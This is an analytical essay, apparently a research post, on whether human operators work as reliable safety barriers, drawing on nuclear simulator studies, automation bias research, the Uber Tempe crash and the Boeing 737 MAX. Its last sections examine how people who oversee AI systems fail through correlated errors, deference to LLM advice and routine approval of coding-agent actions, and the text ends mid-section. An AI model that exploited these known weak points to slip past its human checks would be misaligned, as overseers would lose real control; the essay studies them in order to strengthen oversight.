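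The same crews did worse on the next problem. A tube broke inside a steam generator while they were refilling it. The rising water level looked like the result of refilling, and the radiation readings did not rise at first because so little steam was flowing. Three of the four crews missed the 40-minute limit. Two of those three still kept the relief valve from opening, so only one crew's failure would have mattered to the plant at that point.

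These samples are too small to give a precise ratio between failure rates in plain and complicated accidents. When none of 14 crews failed at a task, the NRC researchers calculated that the true failure probability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.13. The high failure rates are better established, because seven failures in ten attempts are hard to reconcile with an error probability as low as 0.1. But the researchers designed these complications to be difficult, so the rates apply only to those faults.

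### What the analysts predicted

Thirteen teams of analysts had estimated the failure probabilities for the Halden tasks without seeing the results. Their estimates for the same task typically differed by a factor of about ten in the feedwater accident and up to 100 in the broken-tube accident, even after the researchers set aside the highest and lowest estimate for each task. No method consistently overestimated or underestimated the probabilities.

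Many teams underestimated the probability of failure for the tasks on which crews did worst. Some had left out diagnosis. One team assumed that crews would understand the situation once they had entered their symptom-based procedures, the same assumption Blackman had objected to in Westinghouse's calculations for the AP600. In the simulator, crews had to keep interpreting what they saw while following the procedures, and they differed widely in how they did this.

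The nine teams in the American study could visit the plant and interview its trainers. Forester and colleagues found less disagreement between the teams' estimates than in the earlier study, but teams using the same method sometimes reached similar numbers for different reasons.

The Halden analysts overestimated how often crews that had failed once would fail again. Most analyst teams made this estimate with THERP's dependence formulas. The seven crews that had let the steam generators run dry had about 25 more minutes to start bleed and feed before the core would be damaged. All seven succeeded, although one had only a minute left.

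Under high dependence, a crew that has failed once fails again at least half the time, and the chance of seven successes in a row is

0.5⁷ = 0.008

Under moderate dependence, with a failure probability of 0.15, the probability of seven successes is 0.85⁷, or about 0.32. So the result is strong evidence against high dependence in this case but is compatible with moderate dependence.

The crews recovered because the situation had changed. After the steam generators ran dry, the two faulty gauges showed flat lines at different levels, which made it easier to see that they were wrong. For crews that had got the alternative water supply working, the pump then stopped, which removed the distraction. The NRC researchers concluded that analysts should pay more attention to the new information a crew will receive, and less to whether the same people are in the same room using the same procedure.

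### Mistakes made before anything goes wrong

In real plants, people often create complications without realising it. For NRC's *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* (2002), a team at the Idaho laboratory looked for such cases in 48 events at American plants, nearly all from 1992 to 1997. Earlier analysts had estimated that most of these events carried at least a one-in-100,000 chance of core damage, given what had failed. The team dropped 11 events in which people had played no direct part and studied the other 37.

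The team found 270 human errors in these events. It classed 220 as latent, meaning that they were made earlier but their effects appeared only when the event began. The other 50 were active errors, which started the event or occurred during the response. Latent errors have many more opportunities to occur, because design and maintenance go on for years while the response to an event may take an hour. The larger number of latent errors therefore does not mean that operators are more reliable than designers or maintenance workers.

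The team also estimated how much of the added risk came from human error in the 23 events it could model. Its summary gives an average of 62%, but the results for individual events list 100% for 19 of the 23, and their simple average is about 92%. Both figures need caution because they include risk that human error only partly caused. The team asked five questions about each failed component, such as whether poor maintenance had made the failure more likely, and if any answer was yes, it attributed the whole failure to human error.

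Latent errors can make operators more likely to fail when equipment has failed, because the same error can disable the equipment and mislead the crew. This happened at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas in January 1996, when ice crystals formed in the cooling water and blocked the intake screens. The warming system that should have prevented this was badly designed because of a weakness in the plant's engineering. Because of the same weakness, engineers had not properly checked the assumptions about icing in the operators' documents, so the crew was slow to recognise the ice.

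At Arkansas Nuclear One, long-standing faults in a safety display forced operators to do calculations by hand during an event. In 41% of the 37 events, the plant had failed to act on earlier warnings, such as notices from the industry or from the plant's own engineers.

An analyst who looked only at individual operators might miss some of the active errors. Fourteen of the 50 involved command or the allocation of staff. When the Oconee plant in South Carolina lost power in 1992, staff at the hydroelectric station that supplied its emergency power took actions that affected the supply without telling the control room.

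Despite these errors, crews ended all 37 events safely. This is weak evidence that crews are reliable, because most of the events still had several working barriers against core damage. For the 23 modelled events, the calculated probabilities of core damage add up to only about 0.018. If crews had been so much worse than the models assumed that the true risk was ten times higher, the chance of no core damage would still have been over 80%.

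### Crews that saved their plants

Better evidence about operators comes from events in which little else was working, such as those at Browns Ferry and at Davis-Besse on June 9, 1985. Davis-Besse lost its main feedwater, and an operator trying to start the backup supply early pressed the wrong pair of buttons. The control system responded as if both steam pipes had broken, cutting off the backup water to both steam generators. The two backup pumps then ran too fast and shut down automatically. When the operator corrected the mistake, the valves he had closed would not reopen from the control room.

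Operators ran to the pump rooms, opened the valves by hand and restarted the pumps. Another crew member started a spare pump after putting back the fuses that had been removed to disable it. The relief valve on the pressurizer also stuck open, as it had in 1977, but this time an operator quickly closed the backup valve. The crew restored feedwater after about 12 minutes, and the core was undamaged.

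The crew had little time, a great deal to do and an error of its own to repair, but it understood the main problem because everyone could see that the steam generators were getting no water. The outcome supports the simulator results, in which crews did well at difficult tasks once they knew what was wrong. It doesn't show that every decision was sound. The procedure called for bleed and feed, but the shift supervisor held off because he expected the pumps to return soon. If he had been wrong, the delay could have made the accident much worse.

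After the tsunami of March 11, 2011, operators at two neighbouring Japanese plants had very different amounts of information about their reactors. At Fukushima Daini, the flood disabled the cooling of three of the four reactors, but one outside power line survived and the control rooms kept their instruments. Some 200 workers laid about nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand, and by March 15 all four reactors were safely shut down. At Fukushima Daiichi, crews lost most of their power and many of their gauges. For hours, people managing the response believed that an emergency cooling system on the first reactor was working when it was not. Three reactors melted down. Daiichi also suffered far more physical damage, so the loss of gauges explains only part of the difference.

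### The failures nobody investigates

Investigators wrote at length about what the Davis-Besse crew did in 1985 because so much equipment had failed. An operator who notices a failed controller and starts a pump by hand within a minute may leave only a line in a logbook. If that operator fails and the plant is damaged, investigators will spend months on the case.

This creates a selection problem for anyone who tries to estimate operators' reliability from accident reports. Suppose a control system fails 1,000 times, with an operator as the only remaining barrier:

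| | Operators fail 1 time in 100 | Operators fail 1 time in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures that operators catch | 990 | 500 |
| Accidents | 10 | 500 |
| Share of accidents in which an operator failed | 100% | 100% |

Accident reports alone can't show how often operators fail when the system fails, because every report would include an operator failure whether operators were excellent or terrible. To get this probability, an analyst has to divide the number of accidents by the total number of system failures, including those that operators caught.

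Relief valves in Babcock & Wilcox plants had stuck open nine times before the accident at Three Mile Island, without damaging a core. Counting Three Mile Island, about one stuck valve in ten led to core damage, whereas that accident alone would suggest that operators fail when a valve sticks open. But one in ten is not the operators' failure probability, because some of the reactors were easier to save than others. In 1977, the Davis-Besse crew cut off its emergency cooling, yet the case counts as a success because the core was not damaged.

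Reports of less serious events help because they include cases that ended well, but they also have selection problems. The Idaho team chose events partly because people had contributed to them, so its finding that every event included human errors is weak evidence of how common such errors are. People had contributed to 37 (77%) of the 48 events the team started with, but those 48 included only events that a risk calculation had rated as dangerous enough to consider. Investigators may also look harder for mistakes when the outcome is bad.

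The simulator experiments largely avoid this problem because the researchers chose the faults beforehand and counted both the crews that succeeded and those that failed. They are the best evidence that a misleading fault sharply raises the operator's failure probability. Three Mile Island is a single case, but it is documented well enough to show that an equipment failure can cause an operator error. An analyst who assumes that equipment failures and operator errors are independent has to explain why that could not happen in the plant under study.

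Accident reports can also reveal how much worse one kind of failure is than another, if the plant keeps good records of its equipment. Suppose displays were misleading in 85% of accidents but in only 10% of all system failures. The odds of a misleading display are then 85 to 15 among accidents and 10 to 90 among system failures, and dividing one by the other gives

(85/15) ÷ (10/90) = 51

Operators with misleading displays were therefore about 50 times as likely to fail as those without. Epidemiologists use similar reasoning to study rare diseases. The method needs honest records of harmless equipment failures, including what the displays showed at the time. It gives only a ratio, and to estimate the probability itself, a plant also has to record how often its operators caught the failure.

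## What changes when the operator supervises automation?

The crews at Three Mile Island and in the Halden simulator were already busy when their instruments gave misleading readings. People who supervise automation have little to do for long stretches, and may then have to take over within seconds. The classic account of why this is hard is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

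She argues that engineers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with those they could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Automation therefore removes the easy parts of the job and can make the hard parts harder.

### What the operator loses

An experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly in a few steps, whereas a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge pointed out that manual skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching a machine may now control it like a novice. But the operator usually has to take over because something is wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

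Operators also forget knowledge they rarely use, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by controlling it. The supervisors of the first automated plants had once run them by hand, but Bainbridge reported a worry that later generations would lack that experience.

Operators also need to know the plant's current state. On manually controlled plants, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who suddenly has to take over from the automation starts without that knowledge.

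Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators write down readings does not reliably keep them attentive, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

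Checking the computer's decisions is harder still. Engineers often install a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, so the operator cannot check each decision in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating until it no longer can. Two years after Bainbridge's paper, one of the four engines on a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific, and the autopilot kept the wings level by steering further and further against the uneven thrust. When the captain switched it off, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he recovered control. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) listed his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause.

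Bainbridge thought automatic systems should fail obviously. She also suggested that operators control the process by hand for part of each shift or practice on a simulator, though simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice.

### Which skills fade?

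Bainbridge made her argument with few measurements of her own. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested her claims about skill in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014) by putting 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and taking away various kinds of automation. The pilots still flew fairly well by hand, even when they rarely practised. They had much more trouble tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Bainbridge seems to have been more right about thinking skills than about physical control, at least for pilots who had first learned to fly by hand.

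Very short spells of automation do not seem to do much harm. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), people alternated between doing a task by hand and letting a computer do it, in ten-minute blocks, and showed no lasting loss when they took the task back. But ten minutes is too short to test a theory about skills that fade over months or years. A 2025 study of Polish doctors is closer to the case Bainbridge had in mind. The doctors found fewer growths in unaided colonoscopies after their clinics introduced AI assistance, though other changes at the clinics may have contributed.

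### Watching a machine that usually works

In a second experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues measured how often people miss a fault that the automation has already missed, which is very close to the number an analyst needs.

Twenty-four adults had three jobs on a simple flight simulator. They tracked a target with a joystick, managed the fuel by hand, and supervised a computer that watched four gauges and corrected any that went wrong. There were 16 faults in each ten-minute block. When the computer missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice it and press a key. The display gave no alarm, and a green "OK" light stayed on throughout, falsely indicating that nothing was wrong.

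The researchers varied how consistent the computer was. For one group, it caught the same number of the 16 faults in every block, 14 for half the participants and nine for the other half. For the other group, it alternated between 14 and nine. Both groups had detected faults well in training, when they monitored the gauges manually.

From the second block onwards, the group with changing reliability caught significantly more of the faults that the computer missed, and after the fourth block it caught more than 80%. The group with constant reliability continued to catch few of them. When the researchers switched the computer off for the last 20 minutes, that group improved but still did not catch up. An analyst who had estimated its error rate from the manual training would have greatly underestimated it.

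In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what appears to be the same experiment with an added comparison. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they detected faults very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. This suggests that people neglect a reliable machine because they have other things to do, and that monitoring is less hopeless than Bainbridge made it sound. However, the sessions lasted only half an hour and a gauge went wrong about every 40 seconds, so the experiment did not fairly test her claim about displays on which almost nothing happens.

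The researchers were surprised that people whose computer had constant high reliability did no worse than those whose computer had constant low reliability. The study had only 24 participants, split into four groups, so the researchers could easily have missed a difference. Both computers were far less reliable than real automation, which may work for years without a failure that the operator has to catch.

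### Errors with and without an aid

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking. It can cause an error of omission, when the system fails to report a problem and the operator doesn't notice it either, or an error of commission, when the operator follows a wrong instruction from the system.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reported that people without an automated aid outperformed people with a very reliable but imperfect one. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, described what seems to be the same experiment and added details that complicate that result.

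In the experiment, 80 students did a flight simulation in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that told them what was happening and what to do. It missed six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
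|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 the aid did not mention | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aided students missed 41% of the events the aid did not flag, compared with 3% for the unaided students. They also followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, although the correct readings were on the same screen. Yet they did better overall, because the aid was right 88 times out of 100.

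Whether the aid was worth having depends on how harmful the errors are. Subtracting the figures in the table shows that the aid added about 11 correct responses when it was right and removed about six when it was wrong. It therefore does net harm if a mistake made when the aid is wrong is more than about twice as harmful as one made when it is right. That could easily be true in a cockpit or a control room, because a mistake made when the aid is wrong means that both barriers have failed.

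The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. They estimated that it reported about 81% of events, when it actually reported 94%. Warning people that a system is fallible may therefore do little.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reached a similar view in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a well-known review of this research. They concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both result from how people divide their attention. Complacency appeared mainly when people had several tasks at once. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Automation bias also affected teams, so adding a second supervisor does not add an independent barrier.

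### Rare faults and cautious observers

People also miss things simply because the things are rare. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), observers missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

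Observers might miss more targets because they see less well, or because they need more evidence before saying "yes". Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the two causes. Suppose an airport inspector's impressions of how dangerous harmless bags are follow a bell curve, and impressions of bags with weapons follow the same curve shifted up by three standard deviations. An inspector who sets the threshold for stopping a bag halfway between the two averages misses 7% of the weapons and stops 7% of the harmless bags. An inspector with equally good eyesight and a higher threshold can miss 30% of the weapons while stopping only 0.7% of the harmless bags.

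| Out of 10,000 bags, 100 with a weapon | Halfway threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons missed | 7 | 30 |
| Harmless bags stopped | 661 | 66 |
| Total errors | 668 | 96 |

The higher threshold makes sense if all errors matter equally, but it is a poor choice if missing a weapon is more than about 25 times as bad as stopping a harmless bag.

The experiments fit this explanation. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, observers' thresholds rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. It found no clear difference between professionals and novices.

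The true shift may be smaller. Shifts were larger in small studies than in big ones, which can happen when journals reject weak results. Caruso and colleagues also could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

They also found a much larger shift when observers learned after each trial whether they had been right. Laboratory experiments may therefore overstate the problem for baggage inspectors, who rarely find out what they missed. But someone supervising an autopilot gets this kind of feedback, because they see after each uneventful minute that doing nothing was correct.

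Few of these studies used targets rarer than 1%, whereas automation may fail far less often than that. Data from an airport screening game suggest that the problem gets worse. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* gives the figures: players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. (The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise.)

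*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) did not find the usual increase in misses for rarer targets, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. If so, the result supports Bainbridge's advice that systems should fail obviously, although engineers tend to remove obvious failures first.

Another remedy is to make targets less rare by adding fake ones, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that such trials, with feedback, reduced misses, though the benefit generalised only to a limited extent. Bainbridge had warned against artificially increasing the rate of computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the computer. They might keep trusting it if they knew that some of the faults were drills but could not tell which ones.

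### The test car in Tempe

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, found that people who see only a brief glimpse of a road also tend to miss hazards when hazards are rare. The operator of a self-driving test car has to catch the hazards the car has missed, which are rarer still.

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The only person in the car was an operator whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle. Each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path.

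The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, so that false alarms would not cause hard braking. The car did not warn the operator until 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds and looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg.

Uber had removed two other safeguards. The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever the test software was driving so that the two systems would not interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the accident with its braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. A few months before the crash, Uber had stopped sending two employees in each car, leaving one person to do both jobs.

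The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because of a personal phone. It added that Uber had not adequately assessed the risks, supervised its operators or dealt with automation complacency. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

A safety analyst needs to know how often operators look at their phones while supervising a car, even if it is reasonable to blame them for doing so. Uber could have found out from the cameras that recorded operators inside its cars, but the NTSB found that the company rarely looked at the recordings. Uber gave up an automatic brake and a second operator while relying on a person whose error rate it had not measured.

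### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing tested how pilots would respond to an automation failure on the 737 MAX, but under easier conditions than the real failure produced.

The MAX had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. It acted when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. Boeing connected it to only one such sensor at a time, so one faulty sensor could activate it repeatedly. Airline pilots' manuals did not explain the system.

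Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would notice the unwanted movement, correct it with the normal controls and, if it continued, switch off the stabiliser's electric motor. Investigators for the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. They also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

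Because of this assumption, Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as a "major" failure. Certification guidance allows major failures up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be rarer than once in a billion hours, and no single fault may cause it. If an activation would cause a crash unless the pilots corrected it, Boeing in effect credited them with reducing the risk by a factor of 10,000.

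On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook, which normally warns that the aircraft is about to stall, and the crew got warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who corrected less strongly. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

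The NTSB examined the assumption about pilots in a 2019 safety recommendation report. Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by making the stabiliser move on its own. It did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause the movement, so the pilots never had to deal with the shaking control column and the other warnings at the same time. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how multiple alerts affect pilots' responses. It recommended that manufacturers consider all the alerts a failure could produce.

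Boeing estimated how pilots would respond to an MCAS activation, but the safety case depended on how they would respond to one caused by a broken sensor. An analyst using ATHEANA, a method for finding situations likely to cause errors, would have asked what else a pilot would see and hear when that sensor failed.

### The flight the night before

The same aircraft, with the same faulty sensor, had flown from Bali to Jakarta the previous evening. MCAS pushed the nose down on that flight too. The crew switched off the stabiliser motor, adjusted the stabiliser by hand and landed safely. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, helped them.

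The captain reported the disagreeing speed and altitude readings afterwards, but not the shaking control column or the use of the cut-out switches. The mechanics did not find the real fault, and because the report left out these details, the next crew did not know what had saved the previous flight.

Accident statistics leave out such rescues, so airlines also send trained observers on ordinary flights. A working group of regulators and industry specialists used such observations in *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), the source of the widely quoted figure that pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights.

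Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA worked out in 2019 what this could mean for airline safety as a whole. They counted about 244 million flights and 388 accidents worldwide over ten years, and took the usual estimate that human error is involved in 80% of accidents. That gives

244 million × 0.2 = 48.8 million flights on which pilots handled a malfunction

388 × 0.8 = about 310 accidents involving human error

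or roughly 157,000 successes for each accident.

Most malfunctions are minor, so pilots did not prevent 48.8 million accidents. Their reliability as a last barrier depends on how many of the malfunctions would have caused an accident without them, which nobody knows. If one malfunction in 1,000 was that serious, and all 310 accidents were cases in which pilots failed to deal with such a malfunction, they failed in 310 of 48,800 cases, or 0.6%. If only one in 100,000 was that serious, they failed in 310 of 488, or 64%. The same observations are therefore compatible with both excellent and very poor performance on serious malfunctions.

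In airline service, a broken sensor is known to have activated MCAS three times, and two of those flights crashed. Three cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but they are very hard to reconcile with the assumption that pilots reduce the risk ten-thousandfold.

### When people do help

An operator's ability to take over from automation depends heavily on the time available. Bainbridge thought people could manage a shutdown if the process could be left for several minutes while they worked out what was wrong. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. By that standard, nobody should have counted on the operator in Tempe to react to the car's final alert.

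Enough time can even make up for confusing signals. In November 2010 an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 exploded shortly after take-off from Singapore, damaging many of the aircraft's systems and setting off dozens of warnings. The aircraft was still controllable, so the crew kept it in the air and spent about 50 minutes working through the messages before preparing to land. Five pilots were in the cockpit, two of them to carry out checks. All 469 people on board survived.

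Practice helps most when it covers the failure that occurs. Airline pilots regularly rehearse engine failures in simulators, including the warnings and uneven thrust. The Lion Air crews had never trained for a false MCAS activation. Boeing expected them to treat it as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they had learned about. But a runaway stabiliser usually moves continuously, while MCAS stopped when the pilot corrected it and started again about five seconds later.

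Clear signals can also come too late to help. Boeing had already told airlines how to respond to a false MCAS activation when Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019. The crew recognised the problem and used the cut-out switches. But the engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the manual wheel too hard to turn. The pilots turned the electric motor back on, apparently to get help raising the nose, and MCAS pushed it down again. All 157 people on board died.

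That crew knew more than the Jakarta crew and did much of what the instructions required, but it no longer had effective control over the stabiliser. To act as a barrier, a person needs effective control and permission to use it. On an ordinary flight with a minor malfunction, pilots usually have both, along with a familiar checklist and time to read it.

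## Does the multiplication hold for people who oversee AI systems?

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, multiplied a person's error rate by an AI system's to argue that even a mediocre AI can make a laboratory safer. The makers of a test of laboratory safety had concluded that current AI models were unsafe to use, because they could not identify more than 70% of hazards. Radpour replied that a hazard goes unnoticed only if the researcher and the AI both miss it. If the researcher misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 40%, both miss

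0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08

or 8%. Radpour's AI backs up a person, whereas an overseer backs up an AI, but the arithmetic is the same either way.

Radpour attached a condition, which is that the errors must be "weakly correlated", and warned that the most dangerous errors arise when people uncritically accept wrong AI output. But 8% is the right answer only if the errors are not correlated at all. If *p* and *q* are the two error rates and *r* is the correlation between the errors, the probability that both miss is

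pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The correlation is zero if the errors are independent and positive if they tend to fall on the same hazards. With Radpour's error rates, the square root is about 0.196, so a correlation of 0.3 gives 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.196, or about 14%.

| Correlation between the errors | Both miss the hazard | Person misses it, given that the AI has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 25% |
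| 0.3 | 14% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 44% |
| 0.61 (the highest possible here) | 20% | 50% |

The researcher and the AI cannot both miss a hazard more often than the researcher misses one, so their joint miss rate cannot exceed 20%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, the AI prevents about six misses per 100 hazards instead of the 12 that Radpour calculated.

If the person and the AI have the same error rate *p*, the formula gives the person's chance of missing what the AI has missed as *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). THERP's formulas for levels of dependence have the same form, with *r* equal to 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high.

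Correlation between errors increases the joint failure rate by a much larger factor when errors are rare. If a person and an AI each err once in 1,000 cases and their errors are independent, both err in one case in a million. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both err in about one case in 3,300, which is 300 times as often.

### Judging the same cases separately

A person's errors and an AI's are likely to be somewhat correlated even if neither sees the other's answers, because some cases are hard for anyone. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 members of the public and four large language models to tell real photographs from AI-generated copies. The photographs were of the kind people submit in small legal disputes, such as pictures of damaged parcels or spoiled food. People's errors correlated with a single model's at 0.26 to 0.34, while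 the models' errors correlated with each other at 0.66 to 0.84.

Tan and colleagues describe the errors of people and models as largely uncorrelated. That is fair by comparison with the models, but a correlation of 0.3 would cancel half the benefit in Radpour's example. Part of the correlation probably comes from images that were hard for both people and models. On pictures from one of the best image generators, people were right 48.5% of the time, no better than guessing, and the models detected 5.9% on average.

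Independently written computer programs show the same effect. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 versions of one program. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) cite this experiment as a warning to hospitals that want an LLM to catch their doctors' mistakes. They add that LLMs learn largely from text written by people and may absorb the habits of thought that mislead doctors. But they also cite a comparison on 2,133 medical cases, in which doctors' errors differed more from LLMs' errors than different LLMs' errors differed from each other.

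A small correlation between human and model errors is easy to overlook and hard to measure. In an invented example, Amoei and colleagues suppose that a hospital checks 1,000 cases and finds that only the doctor was wrong in 8%, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. The doctor was therefore wrong in 9.5% of cases overall and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.71% of cases. A correlation of only about 0.1 thus makes shared errors about twice as common as the multiplication predicts.

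A hospital might require proof that shared errors are no more than 1.2 times as common as independence predicts. With the error rates in this example, a doctor and a model whose errors were independent would pass in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000. Few organisations that use AI will have 20,000 cases with known answers.

### After people see the AI's answer

An overseer normally does see the AI's answer, and it can change the overseer's own judgment. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured the change directly. They gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an LLM that looks up medical texts and cites them, and could revise their own. The published counts give this breakdown:

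| | Decisions | Physician right before seeing CORA's answer | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA was right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| CORA was wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

When CORA was wrong, physicians were wrong in 48% of cases before they saw its answer and in 66% afterwards. The correlation between their errors and CORA's rose from about 0.15 to 0.49. These physicians had committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, which is a common recommendation for keeping judgment independent.

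CORA was wrong in 12.5% of decisions, and the physicians working alone were wrong in 29.2%. If a clinic treated the physician as a barrier against CORA's mistakes, multiplying these rates would predict that both would be wrong in 3.7% of decisions. After the physicians had seen CORA's answers, both were wrong in 8.3%.

The advice still did much more good than harm, since the physicians' errors fell from 215 to 128. A physician who defers to a system that is right seven times out of eight will usually benefit. But deference makes the physician a worse check on the system, as it did with the students in Skitka's flight simulation.

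CORA's citations made this worse. Some physicians had been right when CORA was wrong. Of those who thought that none of CORA's sources supported its answer, 23 of 25 kept their own. Of those who thought that at least one source did, only eight of 23 kept theirs. The difference is large, though the groups are small. The citations were supposed to help physicians check CORA's answers, but when CORA was wrong they could mislead physicians, as a false instrument reading misleads an operator.

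Other experiments have found similar losses. In a 2026 trial that Amoei and colleagues describe, physicians who received wrong LLM recommendations lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in using AI. In an earlier experiment, 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms, 12 of which the researchers had deliberately paired with a wrong AI suggestion. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inexperienced readers were right 79.7% of the time without a wrong suggestion and 19.8% of the time with one. Very experienced readers had a smaller drop, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

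Some studies give much lower figures. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists' accuracy fell after AI advice in 0.6% of observations, and in which they adopted a wrong AI answer in 0.2%. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 pathology assessments, or about 7%. (Right advice corrected 29, so the experts would have done slightly better without it.)

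These percentages are low partly because they are calculated over all observations, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Wrong advice from CORA overturned a correct answer in 17 of 736 decisions, or 2%. But physicians had been right while CORA was wrong in only 48 decisions, and they gave up the right answer in 17 of those, or 35%. The conditional failure probability that a safety analyst needs is 66%, which is higher because it also includes physicians who were wrong from the start.

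A doctor's answer can also influence an AI system's. In a trial of doctors working with an LLM, researchers looked closely at 58 cases. When the LLM answered after the doctor, its answer included all the doctor's suggested diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it answered first. An LLM asked for a second opinion may therefore repeat the doctor's own.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises randomised trials, published in 2025 and 2026, in which LLMs improved doctors' performance but doctors using an LLM were not necessarily better than the LLM alone. A doctor can catch some of the model's errors but wrongly overrule it about as often, and an average score does not show how often each happens.

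### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents are LLM-based programs that write software and run commands on a user's computer. They often stop to ask the user for permission, which makes the user a barrier between a bad command and its effects. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests.

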